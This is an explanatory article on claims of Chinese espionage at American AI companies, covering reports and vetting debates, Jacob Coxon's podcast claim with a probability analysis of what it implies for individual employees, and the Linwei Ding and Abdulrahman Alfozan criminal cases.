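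### The April 2025 report

The unnamed report is almost certainly *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), because the senators' summary follows its wording closely. Jeremie and Edouard Harris are brothers who run Gladstone AI, an American company that works on AI and national security. They spent a year studying what a government project to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would need to keep its work from China. They interviewed more than 100 people, including researchers and executives at the top AI companies, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators. They named hardly any of the interviewees and blacked out some passages of the published text.

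In a 2024 report, they had already passed on insiders' claims that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. One researcher told them of a running joke that his company was "the leading Chinese AI lab". Edouard Harris told The Washington Times (2024) that, according to an insider, a security official at one company had little idea how China steals technology. Like Aschenbrenner's account of HR, this story may be true, but no outsider can check it.

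The brothers wrote that Chinese intelligence routinely uses people's family and financial ties to the mainland to pressure them. Intelligence professionals told them that this pressure escalates from limits on relatives' healthcare or careers to seizure of property, imprisonment of relatives and physical intimidation in the United States. They said Beijing does this to some US citizens of Chinese origin as well as to Chinese citizens. The brothers also wrote that Chinese researchers had been "invaluable" to American technology and would continue to help the country compete.

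The senators left out a footnote to the first claim they repeated, the one about ethnicity. In it, Harris and Harris acknowledged that public sources tend to stress Chinese nationality rather than ethnicity. They preferred ethnicity because several unnamed former defence and intelligence officers had been "very clear" about it, and because they thought it fitted some of Xi Jinping's recent statements. The officers may well be right, as Beijing does claim a bond with Chinese people overseas. But the distinction matters a great deal to Chinese Americans. A third-generation American called Chen is no more of a concern than anyone else if Beijing targets nationals, but some of her colleagues will conclude that she is if it targets by ethnicity, even though that would only make her someone China might approach.

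Other claims also rest on very little evidence. The brothers' only figure for company staff came from one senior researcher at one company, who told them that "well over 50%" of researchers were foreign-born and that a "pretty high portion" of employees were Chinese nationals. In the summary, this became a claim that a large fraction of researchers in American labs are Chinese nationals. Their most vivid story came from a former security executive, who said that Chinese students in a Berkeley dormitory panicked when a power cut took down the internet. They had to check in at fixed times and feared that a mother's insulin might not arrive if they missed a check-in. The executive had heard this from counterintelligence staff, who had heard it from a dormitory assistant. He called the students "operatives", but by his own account they were frightened young people whom a government was tracking.

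The report's boldest claim is that all the leading American companies are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated". The evidence includes a former defence official's opinion and much testimony that security was weak. Weak security makes penetration likely, and a security team is right to plan as if it had happened. Harris and Harris reasoned this way when they wrote that "we should assume" China knows every algorithmic secret American companies hold, though they admitted they had no specific information about which Chinese companies had received the secrets. A former senior intelligence official told them of non-public cases in which China had obtained unpublished Google research and spread it among university students. This allegation is more specific than any the executives made in 2025, and a government that knew of such cases could confirm them without naming anyone.

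The report attracted more praise than scrutiny. War on the Rocks credited the brothers with "extraordinary inside access", which it attributed to their relationship with the federal government. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* called the report "hawkish in tone" but noted that it took no side on whether the government should start such a project. The sharpest disagreement in print may be one that Harris and Harris themselves included. They had written that most executives underestimate foreign espionage, and a former OpenAI researcher objected that OpenAI's leaders understood the danger but did not care, because the government would at most punish them lightly. He added that this was a guess.

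### What companies have changed

Companies were tightening their checks well before the senators wrote. In June 2024, the month Aschenbrenner complained of almost no background checks, the Financial Times reported that Google and OpenAI were among the firms screening staff and job applicants more strictly. PYMNTS's *Tech Firms Tighten Staff Scrutiny Over China Spying Concerns* summarised the article, which cited unnamed people working directly with the companies. They also said that Sequoia, a large venture capital firm, had encouraged some of the start-ups it backs to do the same. H.R. McMaster, a former White House national security adviser who now advises technology companies on espionage, called the threat "absolutely real" and said the companies he worked with were doing all they could. The newspaper also mentioned worries about rising xenophobia. PYMNTS did not describe the new checks,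 so it is unclear whether they were different for Chinese applicants.

More is known about OpenAI's tighter controls of 2025, again from unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times. The most important was "tenting", which means that only people admitted to a project can see its code and data. According to The Decoder, staff working on o1, a model developed in 2024 under the name Strawberry, could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. OpenAI was therefore using tenting before DeepSeek's success in January 2025, which some accounts treat as the cause of the tighter controls. SiliconANGLE added that the company kept some systems off outside networks and blocked unapproved internet connections on others. It had also hired a security chief from the software company Palantir and appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the NSA, to its board.

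OpenAI said on the record only that it was "investing heavily" in security and privacy. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* reported that the company insisted it was not reacting to any particular breach.

Tenting resembles what Aschenbrenner asked for, and it has the drawback he predicted. One person told the Financial Times that "you either had everything or nothing", though access later became more finely graded. Tenting also ignores where people were born, so an innocent colleague outside the tent has no reason to feel accused.

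AI companies' published safety policies include security commitments, but these may not cover spies recruited by a government. Amodei said in early 2025 that Anthropic's measures were not yet meant to stop states, and an employee who copies model weights because Beijing has threatened his parents is part of a state operation.

### Whom to check

In January 2026, eleven senators proposed the strictest answer, a ban on Chinese citizens, though for the Energy Department's national laboratories rather than for companies. The Tribune's *US senators urge ban on Chinese citizens at national labs*, which carried an account from The Epoch Times, reported that they told the energy secretary that Chinese law obliges every citizen to support intelligence work and that Beijing intimidates people abroad. About 3,200 Chinese nationals, not counting permanent residents, were cleared to work at the laboratories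 in the 2024 fiscal year. The senators doubted that the department could vet so many, particularly because China conceals people's ties to the Communist Party. Two of them, Tom Cotton and Mike Lee, wrote again in June, and *Chinese Access to US Labs Draws Senate Scrutiny* (2026) reported that they had introduced a bill, the GATE Act, to limit access.

Their argument about vetting is serious. American vetting has two limits that no improvement would remove. A background check covers a person's past, but Beijing can threaten his parents the week after he passes. Many of the records an investigator would want are also in China, controlled by the government he is trying to guard against.

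But a ban on Chinese nationals would not stop Beijing from pressuring US citizens with parents in China, which Harris and Harris say it also does. It also would not address people who sell secrets for money. And an AI company would lose more from a ban than a laboratory that can draw on other staff, because so many of its researchers are Chinese.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had placed Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under export controls that barred every foreign person from accessing them, inside or outside the United States. According to Fortune (2026), the controls covered Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

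An official told Axios that the government had acted because another company claimed to have bypassed Mythos's safeguards, so the order was not a response to spying. It treated Canadian and Chinese engineers alike, and it lasted less than three weeks, too short a time to show whether excluding foreign staff protects secrets. But it established that Washington could shut a company's foreign staff out of their own work overnight. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, cited a report in The Information that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees from the most advanced models at all American companies, but dropped the idea after the industry objected. In August, Democratic senators sent the administration a letter criticizing the order's process and strategic effect, which also mentioned the foreign employees (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). They warned that such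 actions gave customers more reason to adopt Chinese models.

A milder policy would let Chinese nationals hold any job but investigate them more closely. Its defenders can say that investigators are few and should focus on the people Beijing can most easily pressure. They can add that the law already makes companies sort staff by nationality in some cases. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised clients that an employee's use of a controlled model can count as a "deemed export", meaning that showing the model to a foreign national in California is treated like sending it abroad.

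The gain from such targeting is smaller than it seems. The imaginary lab has 1,000 people, 380 of them of Chinese origin, and ten spies, all among the 380. If the company can afford 100 thorough investigations and picks people at random, it will investigate one spy on average. If it picks only from the 380, it will on average investigate 2.6 spies (100 × 10/380) and miss more than seven. Even this example favours targeting, since in reality some spies would come from elsewhere. If the company instead lets only fifty people know the details of a breakthrough, it can investigate all fifty and have half its budget left.

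That is the best argument for checking everyone with sensitive access. Harris and Harris wanted something close to it for a government project, with questions about family and travel, continuous monitoring, and inspection of personal phones and laptops. They also wanted a way to admit foreigners, and suggested expanding a programme that already helps the national laboratories hire them and issuing an executive order to let companies hire and dismiss people based on background checks without facing lawsuits. The senators who cited them asked about closed roles instead.

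The brothers conceded that checking everyone is slow and intrusive. Inspecting phones also won't catch two experts who talk for ten minutes, which the brothers consider long enough to give away a method worth billions. Asking everyone the same questions also affects people differently. An engineer from Ohio can say where her parents live without worrying, but one from Chengdu has to decide whether an honest answer will get her taken off the project. If it does, the next engineer from Chengdu has a reason to lie, and the company will know less about its staff than before it asked.

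## Jacob Coxon's October 2026 claim that Chinese spies work at OpenAI and Anthropic

In early October 2026 Jacob Coxon, a British researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, said on a podcast that he was "90%" sure China had spies at both companies. He named nobody and offered no evidence. He made the claim to argue that American companies should slow down, but most commentators who discussed the subject that month wanted them to hire fewer foreigners.

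### Coxon's career and resignation

Coxon was 27 and had spent his whole three-year career on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns its basic abilities from enormous amounts of data. According to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*, he was a core contributor to OpenAI's GPT-4o and moved to Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of its reputation for putting safety first. He resigned four months later, on 8 September, in a thread on X, accusing both companies of racing towards AI that could improve itself and of "gambling with our lives".

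The thread drew more than 115 million views. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reported that he left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares and still held shares in OpenAI. He had no financial reason to say that OpenAI employed spies, because the claim could only make his shares less valuable. But he was campaigning for a slowdown, and the claim helped his case.

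### What he said about spies

On the PBD Podcast, hosted by the American entrepreneur Patrick Bet-David, Coxon said people did not realise that China already had spies at OpenAI and Anthropic. He said China could also hack the companies whenever it liked, so it could take any American advance and catch up. When Bet-David asked how sure he was about the spies, Coxon answered 90% and added that it was almost certain. Many outlets relied on the South China Morning Post's report of the interview, which *„China deja are spioni” în laboratoarele de AI ale SUA*, from the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, relays at length.

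Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de OpenAI y Anthropic dijo estar "90% seguro"* (2026) reports that Coxon believed this partly because people inside the companies talked about spies, sometimes as a joke, although he considered the matter serious. Such jokes are evidence that staff suspect spying, but not that it has happened. Harris and Harris had reported a similar joke in 2024, so Coxon may have been repeating a rumour that had circulated for years.

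Coxon's work on pretraining made him a good judge of what was worth stealing, because many of the most valuable algorithmic secrets are there. But his job gave him little insight into who might be stealing it, since companies rarely tell researchers about security investigations and a competent spy looks like any other colleague. Similarly, he told Axios in September that he was worried about where competition was leading the industry but had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, publicly agreed with him about the danger of AI, but nobody at either company seems to have publicly backed his claim about spies.

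Coxon tried to limit the harm his claim could do by saying that he didn't want a witch hunt and by rejecting stereotypes about Chinese people. When Bet-David mentioned Mark Chen, an Asian American executive at OpenAI, Coxon made clear that he did not consider Chen a spy. Still, the conversation had moved from a claim that named nobody to a specific Asian American whom nobody had accused.

Coxon expected the government to ban Chinese nationals from the companies. He called this a bit sad, because they were his friends, but thought it would probably happen. He himself asked for stricter vetting. He said the companies did no background checks for what might be a superweapon, which was an exaggeration, since OpenAI had reportedly tightened its screening by 2024. He cited SpaceX as a firm under tighter rules, but admitted that he was no security expert and did not propose a procedure. NDTV's *China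 Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* made his position sound more like a programme, saying that he advocated mandatory background checks and potentially restrictive hiring rules.

Following SpaceX's example would not solve the problem he described, because Beijing can put pressure on the parents of Chinese engineers whether they hold green cards or temporary visas. American export rules on rocket technology treat permanent residents like citizens, so a Chinese engineer with a green card could work on the rockets, while one on a temporary visa would generally need a government licence.

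### Why he thought spies were a reason to slow down

Coxon disputed the usual objection to slowing down AI development, which is that China would overtake the United States. He argued that if China can copy each advance soon after it happens, the American lead can never be longer than the time copying takes. Racing would then bring dangerous systems sooner without making the country safer, and slowing down would give up only a short lead. He also attributed China's speed to copying and stealing from the United States, partly through distillation. If American companies slowed down, China would have less to copy and would slow down too, at least in part.

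One weakness in this argument is that a lead that is short in time can still be large in progress. If copying takes six months and the American companies double their pace, China is still six months behind, but those six months contain twice as much progress. The gap would matter even more if AI began to improve itself, because a model might then gain more ability in half a year than it had in the previous two years. Coxon resigned over self-improving AI, and people who want to race can cite it as the reason even a few months could decide the outcome.

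The argument also depends on how fast Chinese companies would progress with nothing new to copy. If they are six months behind, the American companies stop for two years, and Chinese researchers can manage half the usual American pace on their own, they would catch up in twelve months without stealing anything, and sooner with theft. They would then move ahead for the rest of the pause. At a tenth of the American pace, they would need five years to catch up without theft. Amodei's opinion that DeepSeek's engineers had made important innovations of their own suggests that the true pace is well above a tenth.

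Coxon's answer to this was for companies to slow down together, under an international agreement on how much of their resources they spend on making models smarter and how much on safety research. In his resignation thread, which Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz* printed in Croatian, he was optimistic about cooperation between American companies, but thought that stopping a global race might take expensive measures, such as a temporary ban on raising models' capabilities. An international agreement was less remote than it sounds, because the United States and China had just agreed, during a state visit by Xi Jinping, to start a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for discussing incidents. But each side would need a way to check whether the other was keeping its word. If Coxon was right about the spies, China already had people who could check on the American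 companies, while the United States would have to find a way to check on the Chinese ones.

Others had started from the same premise and reached the opposite conclusion. Techzine's *Anthropic CEO warns of Chinese spying on AI companies* reported in 2025 that Amodei wanted government protection and chip controls to counter theft. Aschenbrenner was willing to accept slower research in exchange for secrecy. Both thought a lead was worth having and therefore worth guarding. President Trump emphasized speed. He has repeatedly said, "Whoever wins AI, wins," and his administration rejected calls to slow down. NDTV pointed out that a company that speeds up without better protection against spies also loses its work to them faster.

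The disagreement is largely about whether the companies can stop theft. If they could secure their methods and weights within a year or two, a lead would last and Amodei's policy would make sense; otherwise, Coxon's argument is stronger. His call for stricter vetting is therefore in some tension with his call for a slowdown, because effective vetting would reduce what China could copy and make a lead more valuable. He could fairly reply that vetting doesn't prevent hacking or distillation.

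A month before the podcast, Coxon had told Axios that there was excessive paranoia in the industry about OpenAI and China, and that companies could use it to justify pushing ahead. This was consistent with his October claim, since one can believe that China has spies and still think that fear of China is a bad reason to race. But a listener who already feared China had little reason to take the October claim as an argument for slowing down.

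### What a 90% chance means for any one employee

Even if Coxon's figure is right, it gives almost no reason to suspect any particular person. If a company has 5,000 employees, each with the same probability p of being a spy, independently of the others, then the probability of at least one spy is 1 − (1 − p)^5000. Setting this equal to 0.9 gives p = 1 − 0.1^(1/5000) ≈ 0.00046, or about 1 in 2,170. The company would have 2.3 spies on average.

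If the whole risk lay with Chinese-born staff, and there were 1,500 of them (also an assumed figure), the same calculation would give each a chance of about 1 in 650 of being a spy. A manager who picked out a Chinese-born engineer as a spy because of Coxon's claim would be wrong more than 99.8% of the time.

The assumption of independence is doubtful, because a spy may recruit a friend, or an intelligence service may work on several people at once. If spies came in groups of five, a 90% chance of at least one group would mean more spies in total. Beijing might instead want only one person in each company, in which case there would be a 90% chance that it had one.

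| How spies occur | Chance for each of 5,000 employees | Chance for each of 1,500, if all the risk is theirs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independently | 1 in 2,170 | 1 in 650 |
| In groups of five | 1 in 435 | 1 in 130 |
| One at most | 1 in 5,560 | 1 in 1,670 |

The last row is a minimum, because a 90% chance of at least one spy means at least 0.9 spies on average, however they are distributed. Coxon's claim sets no maximum, since it would also be true of a company with 200 spies. Someone with other evidence could therefore reasonably put the risk much higher.

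He also said that China had spies at both companies. If his 90% was the chance that both had a spy, and the chances for the two companies were independent, each would need a chance of about 95%, because 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.9. For two companies of 5,000 people, this raises the figures for independent spies to about 1 in 1,680 and 1 in 505.

Birthplace is weak evidence in this calculation, even if every spy is assumed to be Chinese-born. Being one of the 1,500 Chinese-born employees multiplies the chance that someone is a spy by only 3.3 (5,000 ÷ 1,500). By comparison, a flag from a monitoring system that flags 90% of spies and 1% of honest employees multiplies the odds by 90. It raises the chance that a Chinese-born employee is a spy from 1 in 650 to about 12%, and the chance for an employee of unknown background from 1 in 2,170 to about 4%. Most of the people flagged are still innocent, so a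 flag justifies a discreet look at someone's downloads but hardly an accusation.

Even if each person is unlikely to be a spy, two or three well-placed spies could do great damage by passing on many methods. But it is uncertain how well placed they would be. If spies were spread at random through the 5,000, a team of fifty that knew the details of a breakthrough would have only a 2.3% chance of including one. The real chance is presumably higher, because an intelligence service would aim for such teams. Coxon inferred from the presence of spies that China could take any advance at any time, but that would require spies on the right teams. Without them, China would need to hack its way in.

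### Who answered him

Paul Triolo, a specialist in China's technology policy and cybersecurity, wrote on social media that the claim seemed really irresponsible. He criticised Coxon for making the claim but did not show that it was false. The criticism is fair. Coxon could have asked for better security, or explained why a lead might not last, without making a numerical claim about spies that nobody could check. If he had a real reason to suspect someone, it would have been better to tell the FBI than a podcast audience. In his defence, the people who knew whether the companies had caught spies were not telling the public, and a former employee who thinks the danger is being ignored has few ways to make anyone listen.

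In the Chinese-language American press, 世界新聞網's *Anthropic前研究員警告：中國在美國兩大AI巨頭安插間諜* ("Former Anthropic researcher warns that China has planted spies in two American AI giants") stressed that Coxon had given no evidence. Like Antena 3, it printed MacroPolo's 38% figure for Chinese researchers. Coxon had not said that the spies were among those researchers, but placing the figure beside his claim invites readers to assume it. Antena 3 also misread the figure as the Chinese share of all staff at American AI laboratories.

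Neither company seems to have answered Coxon in public. Their silence is understandable, because a company can't prove that it has no spies, and a statement that it trusted its staff would have looked foolish if the FBI later arrested one of them. But it left Chinese-born employees with a most recent statement, from anyone who had worked there, that some of their colleagues were almost certainly spies. No Chinese-born researcher at either company seems to have replied under their own name, and no Asian American organisation seems to have commented publicly on the interview. Coxon had not accused anyone in particular, so anyone who replied would have had to defend their colleagues as a group.

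### Calls to restrict foreign staff

The debate soon shifted away from Coxon. On 13 October, about a week after the interview, the Justice Department announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recording device in a conference room. He is a Saudi national with a green card, so neither a ban on Chinese nationals nor rules like SpaceX's would have kept him out.

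*An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026), a Washington Post article, described the argument that followed. Infobae published a Spanish version, *El arresto de un ingeniero de OpenAI reavivó temores* (2026). The day after the announcement, Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons maker Anduril, and Shaun Maguire, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, argued on X that the industry should concentrate on hiring American citizens. Maguire wrote that Silicon Valley had been as open and as naive as possible about foreign espionage. Their proposal would still allow companies to hire American citizens with relatives in China.

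OpenAI had been arguing the opposite in Washington. In April, Katrina Mulligan, a senior member of its national security team, had called for an "accelerated pathway to citizenship" for foreign hires, whom she described as a "national strategic asset". She estimated that a significant number of OpenAI's employees were not US citizens, including some Chinese nationals, and said only half of the world's top 300 AI researchers were American. OpenAI declined to comment for the Post's article, and Anthropic did not respond.

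Two OpenAI employees told the newspaper that staff were having tense conversations about what a Saudi engineer's arrest would mean for immigrants. On the company's internal Slack, people discussed whether the Trump administration would press OpenAI to stop hiring foreign citizens. The arrest had therefore unsettled a much larger group than the one Coxon had spoken of.

Conservative outlets also widened the question to foreign workers in general. Two days after the announcement, Sexton (2026) asked in a Hot Air commentary, *How Many Foreign Workers at US AI Firms Are Spies?* At the end of the month, Casiano (2026) reported for Fox News, in *Unvetted foreign workers at AI firms raise national security alarms, advocates warn*, that advocacy groups considered foreign nationals at AI companies a threat to national security and blamed a lack of federal oversight. "Unvetted" goes too far, because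 the companies do check their staff, even if the checks would not stop a determined state.

Coxon's prediction of a ban on Chinese nationals has more support than his claim about spies, since officials had already taken steps in that direction. In March Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, wrote in court papers that Anthropic's reliance on staff with ties to China was one of the concerns behind the department's dispute with the company. The June export controls briefly cut off Anthropic's foreign staff from its newest models. Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* warned that the government could do the same with future models from any company.

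There is also evidence against the prediction. Officials had already backed away from a broader bar on foreign employees, and the June controls did not last. A week before those controls, a presidential memorandum directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies secure their models, including by "assisting with personnel vetting." Homeland Security Newswire called on the government to build on this by publishing clear, risk-based rules on which foreign employees may have sensitive access. Government investigators could use intelligence that no company has, such as whether a consulting firm that approached an engineer is a front for Beijing, and that would help a company far more than a former researcher's estimate that it employs a spy.

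## Two criminal cases against AI company staff: Google and OpenAI

Courts have examined very little of what Coxon and others alleged. Prosecutors seem to have brought only two criminal cases against staff of the leading American AI companies over the companies' confidential information, both in San Francisco. Linwei Ding copied files at Google while building a business in China. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of trade secret theft and economic espionage, but the judge overturned the espionage convictions in August. Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national, has pleaded not guilty to secretly recording conversations at OpenAI, and prosecutors have not charged him with espionage.

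### What Ding took from Google

Ding came to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and became a permanent resident in 2021. He copied confidential files to a personal account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* Accounts differ on how much he copied. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* gives more than 500 files, while prosecutors alleged more than 1,000 in the 2025 indictment. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* refers to thousands of pages.

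The files described the hardware and software Google uses to train AI models, including its own AI chips, systems built from graphics processors, a custom networking card and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Prosecutors did not accuse Ding of taking model weights, and the files were much bulkier than the few lines of code Amodei worried about. They could still have been valuable in China, because a company that cannot buy the best chips has a strong reason to learn how to make many weaker ones work together.

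Within weeks of the first uploads, Ding was discussing becoming chief technology officer of Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company. He visited it in late 2022 and began taking part in meetings with investors. In 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, which proposed to build systems for training large AI models. That November he circulated a document claiming that Zhisuan had experience with Google's platform and needed only to "replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said he did not tell Google about either company, and that he arranged for it to look as if he was at work in his American office while he was in China promoting Zhisuan.

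Google took a year and a half to discover Ding's uploads. According to the 2024 indictment, its staff noticed one in early December 2023, but Ding told an investigator that he had only wanted a record of his own work. Google searched his network history and found the earlier uploads only after learning, at the end of that month, that he had appeared before investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. The evidence had been in Google's logs all along, so closer monitoring might have caught him in 2022.

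Vetting would probably not have stopped him. A background check in 2019 could not have uncovered his links to the two companies, because he only began dealing with them in 2022. Rules like those at SpaceX would also have let him in, because he already had his green card when the copying began. A ban on Chinese nationals would have kept him out, but it would also have excluded every innocent Chinese national at Google.

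### What the jury had to find

Prosecutors first charged Ding in March 2024 and expanded the case in February 2025 to seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The trial lasted 11 days. The jurors took three hours to find him guilty on all 14 counts, as Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reported.

To convict Ding of theft, the jury had to find that he took the secrets for the economic benefit of anyone other than Google, including himself. For economic espionage, it also had to find that he intended the theft to benefit the Chinese government or knew that it would. Prosecutors did not have to show that any official had asked for or received any of the files. The verdict therefore did not establish that a Chinese intelligence service had directed him. The Justice Department nevertheless described the case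 as the first successful prosecution related to AI theft by China, according to The Washington Times (2026).

On 20 August the judge, Vince Chhabria, acquitted Ding on all seven espionage counts but let the theft convictions stand. He wrote that the evidence could not show beyond reasonable doubt that Ding "knew or intended" to benefit the Chinese government between May 2022 and April 2023, the period of the copying. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) summarizes the ruling.

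The dates probably mattered a great deal. The strongest links between Ding's plans and the Chinese state are his application to a government-backed talent programme and Zhisuan's promise of a computing platform suited to "China's national conditions". Both came in late 2023, months after he had obtained the files. They are some evidence of what he wanted when he took the files, but he could have taken them to get a better job and thought of government money only afterwards.

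The acquittal leaves open whether Ding had the Chinese government in mind, since a judge can suspect that he did and still find the proof inadequate. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reported that the evidence showed an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft. Twelve days later, at sentencing, Chhabria called it a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". The two descriptions are hard to reconcile unless the August one referred to what Ding did with the material, not how he collected it.

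Ding's lawyers asked for three months of home confinement. Chhabria sentenced him to 12 months less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000. Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years, but the sentencing guidelines suggested zero to six months, which Chhabria considered too lenient. Those guidelines depend largely on the victim's financial loss in theft cases, so the court had presumably not put a high figure on Google's loss. The files could still have been valuable, since Google kept its designs and what a competitor might have gained is hard to price.

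Google, which prosecutors did not charge, said after the January verdict that the jury sent "a clear message that stealing trade secrets has serious consequences" (Axios' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for China* (2026)). Ding is appealing what remains of his conviction. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on his business network (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). The government can impose sanctions without a jury, so they are not further proof that he worked for Beijing.

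### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI's security staff searched an executive conference room for listening devices and found an audio recorder plugged into the back of the television and hidden in toilet paper. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), the company concluded that someone had put it there about two days earlier. Executives used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments.

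Cameras elsewhere in the building had filmed Alfozan near the room about six times that month, although he had no permission to use it. He had worked at Meta for five years before joining OpenAI in July 2025, and he said he worked on its platform for AI agents. OpenAI put a camera in the room. According to the FBI, on 5 October it filmed him coming in and looking behind the television, from which the company had already removed the device. At about the same time, he left a bag containing his wallet, identification and a second recorder in another room. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him the same day.

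In *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device*, Forlini (2026) regarded his return to the room as a breakdown in security. OpenAI told her that it had restricted his access and placed him on leave while coordinating his dismissal with the FBI, but her article does not make clear whether this happened before 5 October. If it did not, the company may have left him free to move around to avoid alerting him, and the new camera produced some of the best evidence against him.

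OpenAI called the recorder sophisticated, and it did encrypt its recordings. But Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026) identified its main component as a small circuit board popular with hobbyists. The device and the forgotten wallet suggest an amateur, though an intelligence service could also use an amateur.

OpenAI said it had "no indications" that the arrested employee had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data, according to a statement quoted in ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). That is reassuring about the files, but secrets discussed in meetings can leak even when a company's weights are secure.

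The complaint charged Alfozan with one offence, using a device to intercept spoken communications, which carries up to five years in prison. It did not explain what he wanted to do with the recordings or name anyone he was working for. In announcing the arrest, however, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said it showed why winning the "global super intelligence race" was a matter of national security. Kash Patel, the FBI director, described protecting such technology as one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities. Readers of the press release could easily have thought prosecutors were accusing Alfozan of spying for a state.

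### The evidence of Saudi ties

Alfozan's lawyer said he "came to the US with a dream" (Combs, 2026, *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’*). On 19 October, prosecutors asked a judge to keep him in jail as a flight risk and alleged that he had Saudi backing (Reuters, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI Employee Accused of Planting Device Had Saudi Backing*). They said his wife and infant son had left for Saudi Arabia that month on business-class tickets that a Saudi military official had bought (CBS News, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*). Magistrate judge Alex Tse found a "significant" risk that Alfozan would not appear in court and refused bail. The indictment of 27 October still charged him only with interception. He pleaded not guilty.

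In November prosecutors described hundreds of audio files on his computer, including dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings from September that he had sorted by date, transcribed and named by content. At least one recording captured a meeting between OpenAI and a foreign government. They also found photographs of a confidential partnership document on his phone. So the security sweep had found the September device within days, but only after weeks of recording.

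The most suggestive evidence concerns his interest in OpenAI's Saudi business. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, citing the Financial Times, reports that he repeatedly used an OpenAI tool to look for details of the company's meetings with Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, and with the Saudi communications ministry. Prosecutors said he was in contact with ministry representatives, including the minister, Abdullah Alswaha, in August and September. If he was collecting information for Riyadh, this suggests he was seeking information about OpenAI's negotiating position and partnerships more than about how it trains models.

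The contacts could have an innocent explanation. Alfozan was OpenAI's only Saudi employee, the Saudi press had praised him as a technology pioneer, and the minister attended a round table he hosted in San Francisco, so he would naturally know officials and be curious about their visit. His lawyers denied that he had any "special or covert ties" to the Saudi government and portrayed him as an overly curious tinkerer. Curiosity might explain the searches, but it is a poor explanation for transcribing and filing dozens of secretly recorded meetings, if prosecutors can prove he did so.

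Prosecutors conceded in November that they were "not aware of any" evidence that the defendant had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent. But on 24 November one of them, Nick Parker, told the court that investigators had found trade secret material on the defendant's computer. Both statements can be true, because someone can possess a trade secret without having stolen it for anyone's benefit.

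That day Tse ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor and a curfew. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," Tse said (The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*). Chhabria, who had acquitted Ding of espionage, also doubted whether Alfozan should stay in custody without evidence for a more serious charge (Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026)).

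The next day, prosecutors asked the court to jail him again. They said his communications with Saudi officials gave him an incentive to flee, and they were due to argue for the request in court on 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026). His trial is set for 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to seek a delay.

### How the case entered the argument over Chinese staff

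Some commentators who were already discussing Coxon's claim about Chinese spies used the arrest to argue against hiring foreigners in general. The case supports a general warning about insiders, because it shows that a trusted employee could record executives for weeks. But it is not evidence about Chinese staff, and a company that had focused its suspicion on them would have been watching the wrong people.

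A more careful argument for vetting focuses on Alfozan's conduct rather than his birthplace. He was in contact with a government minister whose department was dealing with his employer. A company could ask every employee to report such contacts with officials of any country. That would affect far fewer people than a rule about nationality, because most foreign engineers have never met a minister of their home country. A reporting rule would not have exposed a hidden link in this case, since Alfozan's connection with the Saudi government was partly public, but it might have led OpenAI to keep him away from information about its Saudi business.

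### Secrets that allegedly went to American rivals

Other accusations of theft at AI companies involve secrets allegedly taken to US companies. In 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, accusing him of taking secrets about its Grok models as he left for OpenAI, and then sued OpenAI. In January 2026 Judge Rita Lin indicated that xAI had not plausibly linked OpenAI's hiring to any misuse of xAI's secrets (The Vibes' *Federal Judge signals likely dismissal of xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026)), and she dismissed the suit against OpenAI in February.

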